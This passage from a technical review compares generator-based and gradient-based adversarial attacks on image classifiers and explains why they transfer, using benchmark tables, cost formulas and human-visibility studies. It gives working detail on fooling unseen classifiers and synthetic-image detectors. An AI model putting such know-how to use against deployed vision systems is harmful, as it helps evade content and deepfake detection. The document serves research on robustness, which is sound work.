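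Nakka and Salzmann also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers by whether the same pairs of images have similar features in both. A score of 1 means complete agreement. Between VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, the best match for the attacked DenseNet layer scored 0.79, while the two last layers in the comparison scored only 0.45. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 fit the argument less well, because their attacked layers scored 0.76 and their last ones 0.74. Their late features may also be similar because both networks learned the same labels from the same photographs. CKA on clean images also doesn't show that one perturbation will disrupt both networks.

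### LTP against GAP and CDA

Nakka and Salzmann retrained GAP and CDA for comparison and tested all three attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10. The table gives the mean fooling rate on unseen classifiers. (For comics, paintings and X-rays with ImageNet surrogates, the paper's own averages include the surrogate, so the figures here are recalculated without it.)

| Generator trained on | Surrogate trained on | GAP | CDA | LTP |
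|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics | ImageNet | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | ImageNet | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 37.8% | 37.2% | 56.7% |
| Paintings | Chest X-rays | 68.0% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | 37.1% | 34.5% | 60.4% |

LTP was ahead in every row. CDA's relativistic loss gained three to five points over GAP when the training images were photographs, comics or paintings and the surrogate had been trained on ImageNet. It gained nothing with X-ray images, and with the X-ray surrogate it did worse than GAP. The benefit Naseer and colleagues measured for their loss therefore doesn't extend to the most distant domains.

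These results also depend on training details. With ChexNet as the surrogate and paintings as the training data, CDA fooled DenseNet-121 on 29.0% of images in the original paper and on 55.3% in Nakka and Salzmann's repeat with the same budget.

Comics and paintings work as training data because they activate many of the same filters as photographs. Nakka and Salzmann compared the 80 most active filter maps in a middle layer of DenseNet-121 and found that paintings matched ImageNet much better than X-rays did. X-rays have no colour and little texture, so a generator trained on them learns little about disrupting the filters that matter for photographs.

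LTP also transferred to object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. With a budget of 16, LTP generators trained on comics against ImageNet classifiers lowered the mean average precision of four detectors from 62.7% to 10.0% on average. CDA lowered it to 21.1%.

However, the squared distance can lead the generator to concentrate on the features that are easiest to move, because changing one feature by 4 adds 16 to the loss, while changing four features by 1 each adds only 4. *NAT* (2025) reports this pattern in LTP, whose generator disrupts a few neurons that represent similar concepts and leaves most of the others largely unchanged. An unseen model that relies little on those concepts might resist the attack.

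### BIA's cosine loss and added modules

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who cannot query the target and knows nothing about its task or training data. They train the generator for their attack, BIA, on ImageNet, for which many classifiers are freely available, and then use it on other kinds of images. The generator is trained to minimise the cosine between the middle-layer features of the clean and the changed image. Apart from a constant, this is SSAE's angular loss applied to a middle layer instead of the last features. BIA has no mask and no penalty on changes in the features' length.

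Two optional modules change what the loss sees during training. The first, random normalisation, alters the brightness and contrast of both images before they enter the classifier:

$$RN(x) = \sigma\,\frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are random numbers centred on 0.5 and 0.75. Since $\sigma$ is about 0.23, a typical draw reduces the contrast to 30% of the original. The generator therefore has to find perturbations that still work when images have different pixel statistics. By contrast, ordinary augmentation by cropping, flipping and colour changes weakened the attack on the fine-grained tasks described below when VGG-19 was the surrogate.

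The second module computes an attention map by averaging the features over all filters at each position and taking the absolute value. It then multiplies the features of both images by this map, so positions where many filters respond strongly, often on the main object, have more weight in the cosine similarity. The map is used only in training, and unlike SSAE's mask, it has no learned weights and doesn't limit the change to any pixel.

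### BIA on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass over ImageNet with a budget of 10. They report the accuracy that remains after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. These are the 2022 averages over four surrogates, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169:

| Unseen tasks | No attack | BIA | With random normalisation | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse labels: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, SVHN | 85.4% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
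| Fine labels: species of bird, models of car and aircraft | 90.9% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 36.4% |

Accuracy on the coarse tasks was 67.8% under CDA, five points higher than under plain BIA. The gap was much wider on the fine-grained tasks. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, for example, accuracy was 61.9% under CDA and 29.2% under BIA.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%, but accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, fell only from 96.0% to 90.4%. House numbers have strong, simple shapes that a texture-like perturbation may not obscure.

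Random normalisation helped on both coarse-grained and fine-grained tasks, but attention helped only on the fine-grained ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of most coarse-grained images produces features unlike those of ImageNet photographs. They also point out that the coarse-grained classifiers normalise their inputs differently, which would explain why random normalisation did better there.

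They repeated the VGG-16 experiments with five random seeds. For plain BIA, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.7 points on most datasets and 1.9 on aircraft, so chance cannot explain the large differences between methods. Only small differences, such as 62.8% versus 63.0%, might be due to chance.

### The losses on one feature vector

In the two-feature example used for SSAE, the features also serve as the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the clean image has the features (4, 1). The table shows how each loss rates four possible results of an attack. CDA and LTP try to raise their losses, and BIA tries to lower the cosine:

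| Features after the attack | Label | Cross-entropy | CDA | LTP | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), unchanged | cat | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5), halved | cat | 0.20 | 1.70 | 4.25 | 1 |
| (8, 2), doubled | cat | 0.002 | 0.05 | 17 | 1 |
| (1, 4), swapped | dog | 3.05 | 6.00 | 18 | 0.47 |

Under LTP's objective, doubling the features scores almost as well as swapping them, although doubling makes the classifier more certain of "cat". Doubling scores worse than no change under CDA's objective and no better than no change under BIA's. SSAE's norm loss would penalise it slightly.

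Doubling the features in a middle layer may be less wasteful, because the later layers add constants that change the proportions between features. A change in length can therefore become a change in direction. Only the squared-distance loss rewards changes in length. Neither paper tests both losses at the same layer, so it is unclear which transfers better.

The example also shows a drawback of LTP and BIA, which is that their losses, like SSAE's, don't measure whether the label changes. Cross-entropy and the relativistic loss, by contrast, are highest for the one result that fools this classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA was slightly stronger than BIA on VGG-16 itself, reducing its ImageNet accuracy to 0.4%, compared with 1.6% for BIA. BIA was stronger on the unseen DenseNet-169, where accuracy was 32.4%, compared with 42.7% for CDA.

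### Which layer to attack

In VGG-16, BIA attacks the third pooling layer and LTP attacks the convolution right after it. The gap is larger in ResNet-152, where BIA attacks the end of the second of four groups of residual blocks and LTP attacks the end of the third.

Nakka and Salzmann chose the layers by training generators against about five candidates in each network. The same layer was best for almost every unseen model, so an attacker could choose it by testing on their own models. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* similarly reports that a good layer can be found without knowing the target, though its attack refines one image at a time.

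Zhang and colleagues found that the best layer depends on how far the target's domain is from ImageNet. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an early layer worked best against the coarse-grained classifiers and a middle layer against the fine-grained ones. Against other ImageNet classifiers, a layer in the last group of blocks did better. This last result conflicts with that of Nakka and Salzmann, who found that middle layers worked best on ImageNet too. The two groups used different losses and different amounts of training data, and either difference could explain the conflict.

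SSAE attacks the last features. If Zhang and colleagues are right, this is a reasonable choice for transfer between classifiers trained on the same photographs, as in SSAE's Imagenette tests, but an earlier layer should work better for transfer to another dataset or task. A simple way to check would be to move SSAE's angular loss to a middle layer and repeat its cross-task test.

### What a generator gains from many images

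A gradient attack can exploit an accidental weakness of the surrogate on a single image. A generator has to use the same weights to fool the surrogate on thousands of images, so it should mainly learn patterns that work across many inputs. These patterns may also be more likely to fool another network.

Nakka and Salzmann tested this by using LTP's loss both to run ten steps of PGD on each image and to train a generator. On most surrogates the two had similar fooling rates, at least 94% for PGD and 99% for the generator. On unseen models, the mean rate was 41.8% for PGD and 86.8% for the generator. The loss, layers and budget were the same, so the gain must come from the generator or its training. However, basic PGD is known to transfer poorly, and a gradient attack designed for transfer would have been a stronger baseline.

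LTP's images before clipping fit this explanation, since they contain repeating textures that resemble the patterns the most disrupted filters respond to. In a related result, TSAA transferred much worse when He and colleagues trained a separate generator for each image.

The number of training images seems to matter less than their variety. GAP, CDA and LTP all improved little beyond about 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When Zhang and colleagues trained BIA on 5,794 photographs of birds, it left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 82.6%, compared with 57.4% for the version trained on ImageNet against VGG-16. They conclude that a large dataset is necessary, but the bird photographs are also much more alike than ImageNet's, and the surrogate changed to a bird classifier, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

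Training on more images cannot stop a generator from overfitting its surrogate, because the surrogate stays the same. A texture may fool VGG-16 on nearly any photograph and still have little effect on a network with different filters. LTP trained against VGG-16 on ImageNet fooled that network on 99.3% of images but Inception-v3 on only 46.6%.

Longer training can weaken the attack on defended networks. Naseer and colleagues trained CDA on paintings against Inception-v3 and tested it after each pass through the data. The fooling rate on an ordinary Inception-ResNet kept rising, while the rate on an adversarially trained version of the same network fell. They therefore stopped training early for defended targets, which requires the attacker to have a similar defended model to test on. Slightly blurring the generator's output before clipping also helped against defended networks, but weakened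 the attack on most of the ordinary ones.

Using several surrogates addresses the problem more directly. When Zhang and colleagues trained BIA against four ImageNet networks instead of VGG-16 alone, the accuracy of an unseen bird classifier fell from 53.0% to 29.2%, and that of an aircraft classifier from 60.3% to 36.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%, perhaps because all four surrogates had learned from the same large photographs and had the same weaknesses on small ones.

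## Generators and gradient attacks under the same budget

Nakka and Salzmann compared their generator with plain PGD, which is a weak baseline because it is not designed for transfer. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes gradient attacks that are designed for transfer. It tests them and several generators on the same images, with the same limit on how much each pixel can change. LTP, the best generator in the benchmark, did far better than the simple gradient attacks. It was about level with MEF, one of the strongest gradient attacks, but clearly behind OPS, another of the strongest.

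### What the benchmark measures

The 1,000 test images are ImageNet-type photographs, resized from 299 by 299 to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel value can change by at most 16 levels. Untargeted gradient attacks take ten steps of 1.6 levels each, so a value reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

Wang and colleagues test the finished images on the usual surrogate, ResNet-50, and on seven other undefended networks and five defences. Of those seven, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks. ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches using a mechanism called attention.

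The published averages cover all 13 tests, including the one on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Iterative FGSM averages 27.7%, but 7.7 points of that come from its 99.6% success there. It averages only 19.6% on the seven unseen networks without defences.

### Momentum, MEF and OPS

Iterative FGSM uses only the current gradient at each step. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of the gradients so far:

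$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel are 4, −1 and 3, and $\mu$ is 1. Iterative FGSM brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again. The running totals are 4, 3 and 6, so MI-FGSM brightens it all three times. A quirk of the surrogate that affects only one step therefore matters less, and average success rises to 38.3%.

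MEF (Maximin Expected Flatness) searches for an image whose surroundings also fool the surrogate. An earlier attack, RAP, expresses this aim as

$$\max_{\delta}\; \min_{\|u\|_\infty \le r}\; L(f(x+\delta+u),\, y)$$

where $u$ is a further small change that makes the attack as weak as possible. For example, one perturbation might give a loss of 10 that drops to 1 after a slight change, while another gives a loss of 6 that never drops below 5 nearby. Plain maximisation picks the first, and the max-min objective picks the second. An unseen model's loss has its peaks in slightly different places, so the second perturbation is more likely to work there. MEF solves a similar max-min problem by sampling points around the current image to approximate the worst case. It also reuses gradients from the maximisation in the minimisation. It averages 77.5%, compared with 53.6% for RAP.

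OPS (Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization) computes gradients on transformed copies of the image with random perturbations added. Attacks of this kind typically resize, shift or mask the image. Putting a transformation in front of the surrogate in effect creates a slightly different surrogate, and OPS combines the gradients from many of them. It averages 91.2%, the highest score of any untargeted attack in the benchmark.

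OPS uses many versions of one image to get some of the variety that a generator gets from many training images. The large gap between LTP's generator and PGD was therefore mostly due to the weakness of plain PGD, and an attacker can get good transfer without a generator.

Some newer gradient attacks do worse in the benchmark than an older one, VMI-FGSM. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM average 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign that researchers often compare new attacks with rivals that are too weak. This is also a reason to distrust the lead over gradient attacks that a paper reports for its own generator.

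### GE-AdvGAN and DSVA

CDA and LTP are the oldest generators in the benchmark. GE-AdvGAN builds on AdvGAN but changes the gradient that trains the generator. For each adversarial image, it makes several copies with altered frequencies, for example by strengthening fine detail relative to broad areas of light and dark. It then computes the surrogate's gradient on each copy and uses the signs of these gradients to update the generator. A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (2024), uses "gradient editing" for methods that modify gradients independently of the particular attack.

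DSVA (2025) trains its generator against the features of two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, which learned from images without labels. DINO's features capture overall structure and MAE's capture local texture. The loss compares the features of the clean and changed images by cosine similarity, as in SSAE and BIA.

### Scores on undefended networks

The first column of scores is the published average over all 13 tests. The two group columns average the published scores for the unseen convolutional networks and for the transformers.

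| Attack | All 13 tests | ResNet-50 | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 | Four transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 27.7% | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 52.2% | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
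| DSVA | 58.5% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| CDA | 69.6% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| LTP | 75.1% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 53.5% |

All four generators beat the three simple gradient attacks by a wide margin on the convolutional networks used in the comparison. On the transformers, GE-AdvGAN did only about as well as MI-FGSM.

LTP and MEF scored almost the same on the seven unseen networks, averaging 87.5% and 86.7%. LTP did better on the convolutional networks and on Visformer and Swin, while MEF did better on ViT and PiT. MEF scored higher over all 13 tests because it did better against the defences.

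OPS averaged 96.5% on the same seven networks. Almost all of its lead over LTP comes from ViT (37 points) and PiT (26 points). LTP was slightly ahead on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer. Visformer combines attention with convolutions, which may be why LTP fooled it on 98.4% of the images but ViT on only 53.5%.

LTP dates from 2021, and no later generator in the table has a higher average. Wang and colleagues recommend perturbations based on the meaning of the image for attacks on transformers, and give DSVA as an example. Their own scores offer little support for this, since DSVA beat LTP by about 3 points on ViT but was 32 to 41 points behind it on the other three transformers.

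The benchmark's generator table does not include SSAE, AdvGAN, GAP or BIA. It does include DiffAttack, which averages 48.2%, but DiffAttack optimises each image separately using a diffusion model, so it is not a one-pass generator.

SSAE's results on Imagenette cannot replace the missing test. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many of them closely related, so an attack can succeed by making a classifier confuse two breeds of dog. Imagenette has ten very different classes, so the same small shift might not change the label. To place SSAE in the benchmark, researchers would have to train it against ResNet-50 with a limit of 16 levels and run it on the same 1,000 images.

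### Whether the generators used the same surrogate

Wang and colleagues say they use ResNet-50 unless they specify otherwise. They repeat this in the captions for the gradient attacks but not for the generators, and they do not give each generator's surrogate or training images.

DSVA's loss depends on DINO and MAE, so ResNet-50 is probably an unseen model for it. GE-AdvGAN may also have used a surrogate other than ResNet-50, because it fooled ResNet-50 on only 68.1% of the images but VGG-16 on 90.1%. ADA, another generator, also fooled ResNet-50 less often (71.7%) than VGG-16 (89.4%). The same is true of MTA and AGS, two gradient-based attacks that use their own specially trained surrogates.

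The ResNet-50 weights could also explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend a newer set, which was trained with stronger data augmentation and is harder to fool. If GE-AdvGAN was trained against the older weights, the newer ones would in effect be an unseen model. The scores of LTP and CDA give no such clue, because both methods fooled all four convolutional networks on more than 95% of the images.

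The choice of surrogate can change the results considerably. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) tested several gradient attacks with more than one surrogate. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-152 raised success on ViT from 39.4% to 57.7% for the P2FA attack and from 49.5% to 66.6% for BFA. A 15-point difference like the one between MEF and LTP on ViT could therefore come from the surrogate alone. The 68-point gap between LTP and iterative FGSM on the seven unseen networks is much too large to be explained that way.

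The generators also had an advantage in their training data. If those images came from ImageNet, they closely resembled the test images. CDA did much worse when it was trained on X-rays.

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different families of attacks can be misleading because an attacker can combine them. GE-AdvGAN, for example, trains a generator with transformations from gradient attacks. Training with OPS's transformations might similarly improve LTP, the best generator.

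### Targeted attacks

The benchmark also includes three generators for targeted attacks. The best, M3D, averages 46.8% over all 13 tests. The only targeted attack with a higher average is L2T, at 56.6%, a gradient attack that learns at each step which combination of image transformations to use. On the seven unseen undefended networks, M3D averages 61.9% and L2T averages 77.6%.

M3D trains its generator against two surrogate classifiers and is designed to reduce the disagreement between them. It still performed worse than L2T, which used only ResNet-50.

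OPS ranked first among untargeted attacks but scored 37.7% as a targeted attack. It made ResNet-50 predict the chosen label on 84.4% of the images but averaged only 23.7% on the seven unseen undefended networks. A perturbation that survives many transformations may be good at removing evidence for the right label without reliably adding evidence for a particular wrong one.

Speed matters more for targeted attacks, because the gradient attacks take 300 steps per image instead of ten.

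### Equal limits and unequal visibility

The benchmark measures only attack success, but two attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in how noticeable their changes are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, a large comparison of transfer attacks. The 2025 version covers 23 attacks and 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

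Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants one picture at a time and asked them to judge whether it was original or modified. The pictures were 50 clean photographs and 50 adversarial images from each of four attacks. GI-FGSM is a momentum attack that takes large steps to build up momentum before the attack proper. P2FA changes the classifier's features and then converts the result back into pixels. DiffAttack and LTA (Shaar and colleagues' own attack) change a compressed version of the picture inside an image-generating model.

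The quality scores in the table are for images made against ResNet-50. The size of the change is a root-mean-square value in grey levels, calculated from the reported PSNR. LPIPS compares two images by their features in a trained network. Lower is better for both LPIPS and FID.

| Images | Judged original | PSNR | Size of change | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | – | – | – | – | – |
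| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 dB | 17.4 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 49 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 dB | 13.0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 96 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.3 dB | 19.7 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 97 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 dB | 11.5 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 121 |

PSNR and SSIM did not predict how often participants would spot each attack's images. P2FA made the smallest changes and had the best PSNR and SSIM, but participants spotted its images most often. DiffAttack's changes were about one and a half times as large, with a lower PSNR and about the same SSIM, yet participants took more than half of its images for originals.

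FID ranks the four attacks in the same order as the participants did, though with only four attacks this could be a coincidence.

DiffAttack and LTA made some changes larger than the nominal limit of 16 levels. Their PSNR scores are below about 24 dB, the lowest value possible within that limit. LTA penalises larger changes instead of clipping them, because its pictures come out of a decoder and clipping would interfere with the attack. Even without an attack, compressing and decoding a picture gave a PSNR of only 26.0 dB, which corresponds to a change of almost 13 levels.

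Viewers who could not tell adversarial images from clean ones would have judged them original 91.5% of the time, the rate for clean images, rather than the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the score for guessing. By that standard, DiffAttack's 57% means that viewers still noticed many of the changes. The study is also small, with eight participants judging fifty images per attack, so GI-FGSM and LTA differ by only about one judgement out of 400.

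Smooth changes to an image are not necessarily invisible. LTA's perturbations are mostly broad, gradual changes instead of fine noise, but participants noticed them as often as GI-FGSM's. LTA's were also larger, so the study doesn't show how visible smooth changes are at the same size.

None of the four attacks is a one-pass generator, so the study cannot show whether LTP's images look better or worse than those of MEF or OPS. It does show that viewers easily notice some strong attacks at this limit. AdvGAN's realism test had more favourable results, but it used a much smaller limit and measured something different.

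### An auto-encoder compared with two gradient attacks

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the image quality of a generator with that of gradient attacks. The generator is an auto-encoder trained without a discriminator against four classifiers that detect synthetic images. The gradient attacks are MIG, which averages gradients along a path between a reference image and the input image, and MuMoDIG, which uses several such paths.

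The auto-encoder's images had a mean SSIM of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for MIG and 0.87 for MuMoDIG. The gradient attacks transferred better to unseen detectors. However, they had a limit of 16 levels per value, while the auto-encoder had only a penalty on its average change, so the perturbations differed in size. The table gives the root-mean-square change in grey levels, followed by SSIM:

| Detector | Auto-encoder | MIG | MuMoDIG |
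|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 6.8; 0.94 | 9.9; 0.75 | 9.8; 0.75 |
| GramNet | 6.4; 0.95 | 1.9; 0.98 | 1.5; 0.99 |
| RINE | 3.6; 0.97 | 10.2; 0.75 | 9.9; 0.75 |
| SPAI | 6.2; 0.96 | 6.9; 0.84 | 1.7; 0.98 |

In all eight comparisons between the auto-encoder and a gradient attack, whichever method changed the images less had the higher SSIM. So the auto-encoder's better mean SSIM doesn't show that it produces better images for the same size of change.

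The SSIM approximation from the analysis of SSAE allows a rough correction for perturbation size. On RINE, shrinking MIG's perturbation to the auto-encoder's size would raise MIG's SSIM from 0.75 to 0.96, close to the auto-encoder's 0.97. On SPAI, the same correction gives MIG an SSIM of only 0.87, well below the auto-encoder's 0.96. Perturbation size therefore explains nearly all of the SSIM difference on RINE but little of it on SPAI.

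The rest may come from where the auto-encoder makes its changes, if it favours busy regions as the ATN auto-encoders often did. Awad and colleagues did not test whether human viewers would also find such images less altered.

### How many images pay for the training

Awad and colleagues calculate how many images a generator must produce to make up for its training time:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{T_{train}}{t_{attack} - t_{gen}} \right\rceil$$

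$T_{train}$ is the training time, $t_{attack}$ is the time a gradient attack needs per image, and $t_{gen}$ is the time the trained generator needs per image. The brackets round up to a whole image. Against D³, training took 9,578 seconds on average. MIG needed 15.78 seconds per image and the auto-encoder needed 0.013, so the break-even point is 9,578/15.767, which rounds up to 608 images.

| Detector | Training time | MIG, seconds per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, seconds per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
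|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 | 608 | 5.55 | 1,730 |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 | 7,956 | 0.49 | 5,954 |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 | 1,296 | 2.16 | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 | 1,322 | 2.35 | 4,998 |

The auto-encoder always took about 0.013 seconds per image, while MIG's time varied by a factor of more than 40 depending on the detector. The generator therefore makes up for its training time soonest when the detector is slow to run, even though training against a slow detector also takes longer.

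These break-even points depend on training sets of only 4,000 images. At the speed measured for GramNet, one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take about 14 hours and raise the break-even point with MIG from 7,956 images to about 144,000. LTP, CDA and GAP improved little beyond 5,000 photographs, so training them for that long may not be worthwhile.

The choice of gradient attack matters just as much. Shaar and colleagues measured 0.53 seconds per image for GI-FGSM, 22.7 for P2FA and 68.4 for DiffAttack, working on one image at a time. A generator that trained for 2.5 hours and ran at the auto-encoder's speed would make up its training time after about 17,400 images compared with GI-FGSM, 400 with P2FA and 130 with DiffAttack. These image counts are only illustrative, because the two studies used different graphics cards and networks. Running the gradient attacks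 in batches would raise the counts.

The benchmark gives no times for MEF and OPS. An attack that uses 50 copies of the image at each of ten steps needs 500 forward-and-backward passes, compared with ten for iterative FGSM. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, since many recent attacks transfer better only because they use more.

The formula also assumes that all finished images are equally useful, although the generator and the gradient attack may have different success rates. A lower success rate adds little time for the generator if only the number of successful images matters, because each further attempt is very fast. But if a particular image has to fool the model, attempts on other images do not help, and a slower attack with a higher success rate may be better.

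At the speeds measured on ResNet18, SSAE must generate about 1,600 images to make up for each hour of training when compared with PGD, and about 72,000 when compared with FGSM. Lu and colleagues do not report how long the 40 training epochs took.

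## What the attacks show about image classifiers

A generator is worth training only because it also works on new photographs. LTP's generators, for example, fooled unseen ImageNet classifiers on most of the test images, so the weaknesses they exploit must recur across images and networks. There are three possible explanations, and all could be partly true. Classifiers may respond almost linearly to small changes, they may rely on predictive patterns that people do not see, or some perturbations may act as features in their own right.

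### How much the perturbation depends on the image

If a generator added the same pattern to every photograph and still succeeded, the weakness would lie in the classifier and not in particular images. A simple measure of this is the share of the generator's output that stays constant:

$$R = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_x[G(x)]\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|G(x)\|_2^2\big]}$$

$R$ is 1 for a constant output and close to 0 for outputs with nothing in common. If the generator outputs (5, 5) for one two-pixel image and (5, −5) for another, the average output is (5, 0), so $R$ is 25/50, or 0.5. The SSAE paper shows example perturbations but does not report a measure like $R$.

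$R$ would miss a texture that appears in every output but shifts by a few pixels. Swapping perturbations between photographs would be a more direct test. If a perturbation made for one photograph works almost as well on another, tailoring it to the input adds little to the attack.

In GAP's results on Inception v3, a single fixed pattern achieved about 84% of the success rate of image-dependent perturbations in untargeted attacks, but only 58% in targeted ones. These ratios are an indirect estimate of how much the attacks depend on the image, since the image-dependent generator may have produced patterns quite different from the fixed one.

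Gradient attacks fit their perturbations much more closely to the image. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, used PGD to make targeted perturbations for ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet. When shifted by more than eight pixels, perturbations made for single images produced the target label only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted that far. The same test on SSAE or LTP would show whether their outputs are more like single-image or universal perturbations.

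### Near-linear responses

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation in the paper that introduced FGSM. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, an FGSM step of $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.001 in size, changing every value by 5 levels in the right direction moves the score by about 753. If the directions are random and the weights are equal in size, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 2. This explains why random noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

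A generator could also easily fool a linear classifier. The classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so with two labels, such as cat and dog, one pattern would work best on all cats and its negative on all dogs. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, the pattern would also transfer between them.

Real classifiers are not this linear at the usual perturbation budgets. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten-step iterative FGSM succeeded about twice as often as single-step FGSM on ResNet-50. With a linear classifier, all ten steps would go in the same direction and end at the same image as one full FGSM step.

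Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, mention two further objections to the linearity explanation. Some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. They also reject the idea that using images with many pixels is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, since researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on such images. Linearity explains how small changes can add up, but not why different networks are sensitive to the same changes.

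### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers share this sensitivity because of their training data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that mean nothing to people, and an attack can change those faint patterns without visibly changing the picture.

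They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

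A non-robust feature is useful, meaning that it correlates with the correct label, but an attack can remove or reverse that correlation. Suppose a fine texture has an average value of +0.5 in cats and −0.5 in dogs, so its usefulness is 0.5. If an attacker can shift the value by 1.2 within the perturbation budget, the average for cats drops to −0.7 and the texture predicts the wrong label.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they picked a random target label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict that label. They then gave the changed image the target label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

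In a second version, the target depended on the original label, so that, for example, all dogs became "cats". A classifier that learned from the visible content would do worse than chance on the test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by the original label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

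Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers learned to recognise real cats from perturbed pictures of other things, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of cats.

This could explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the second version of the dataset, then trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often adversarial images made for ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers with that architecture.

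### Replies to the feature explanation

The relabelled images may also contain some robust information, because a small perturbation can slightly change a visible feature. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a published reply and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy when the target labels were random. Leakage can't explain the result when the original label determined the target, because the visible content was then misleading.

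Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them classifies poorly. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can therefore have other causes too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Bugs could help explain why iterative FGSM almost always fools its surrogate but transfers poorly.

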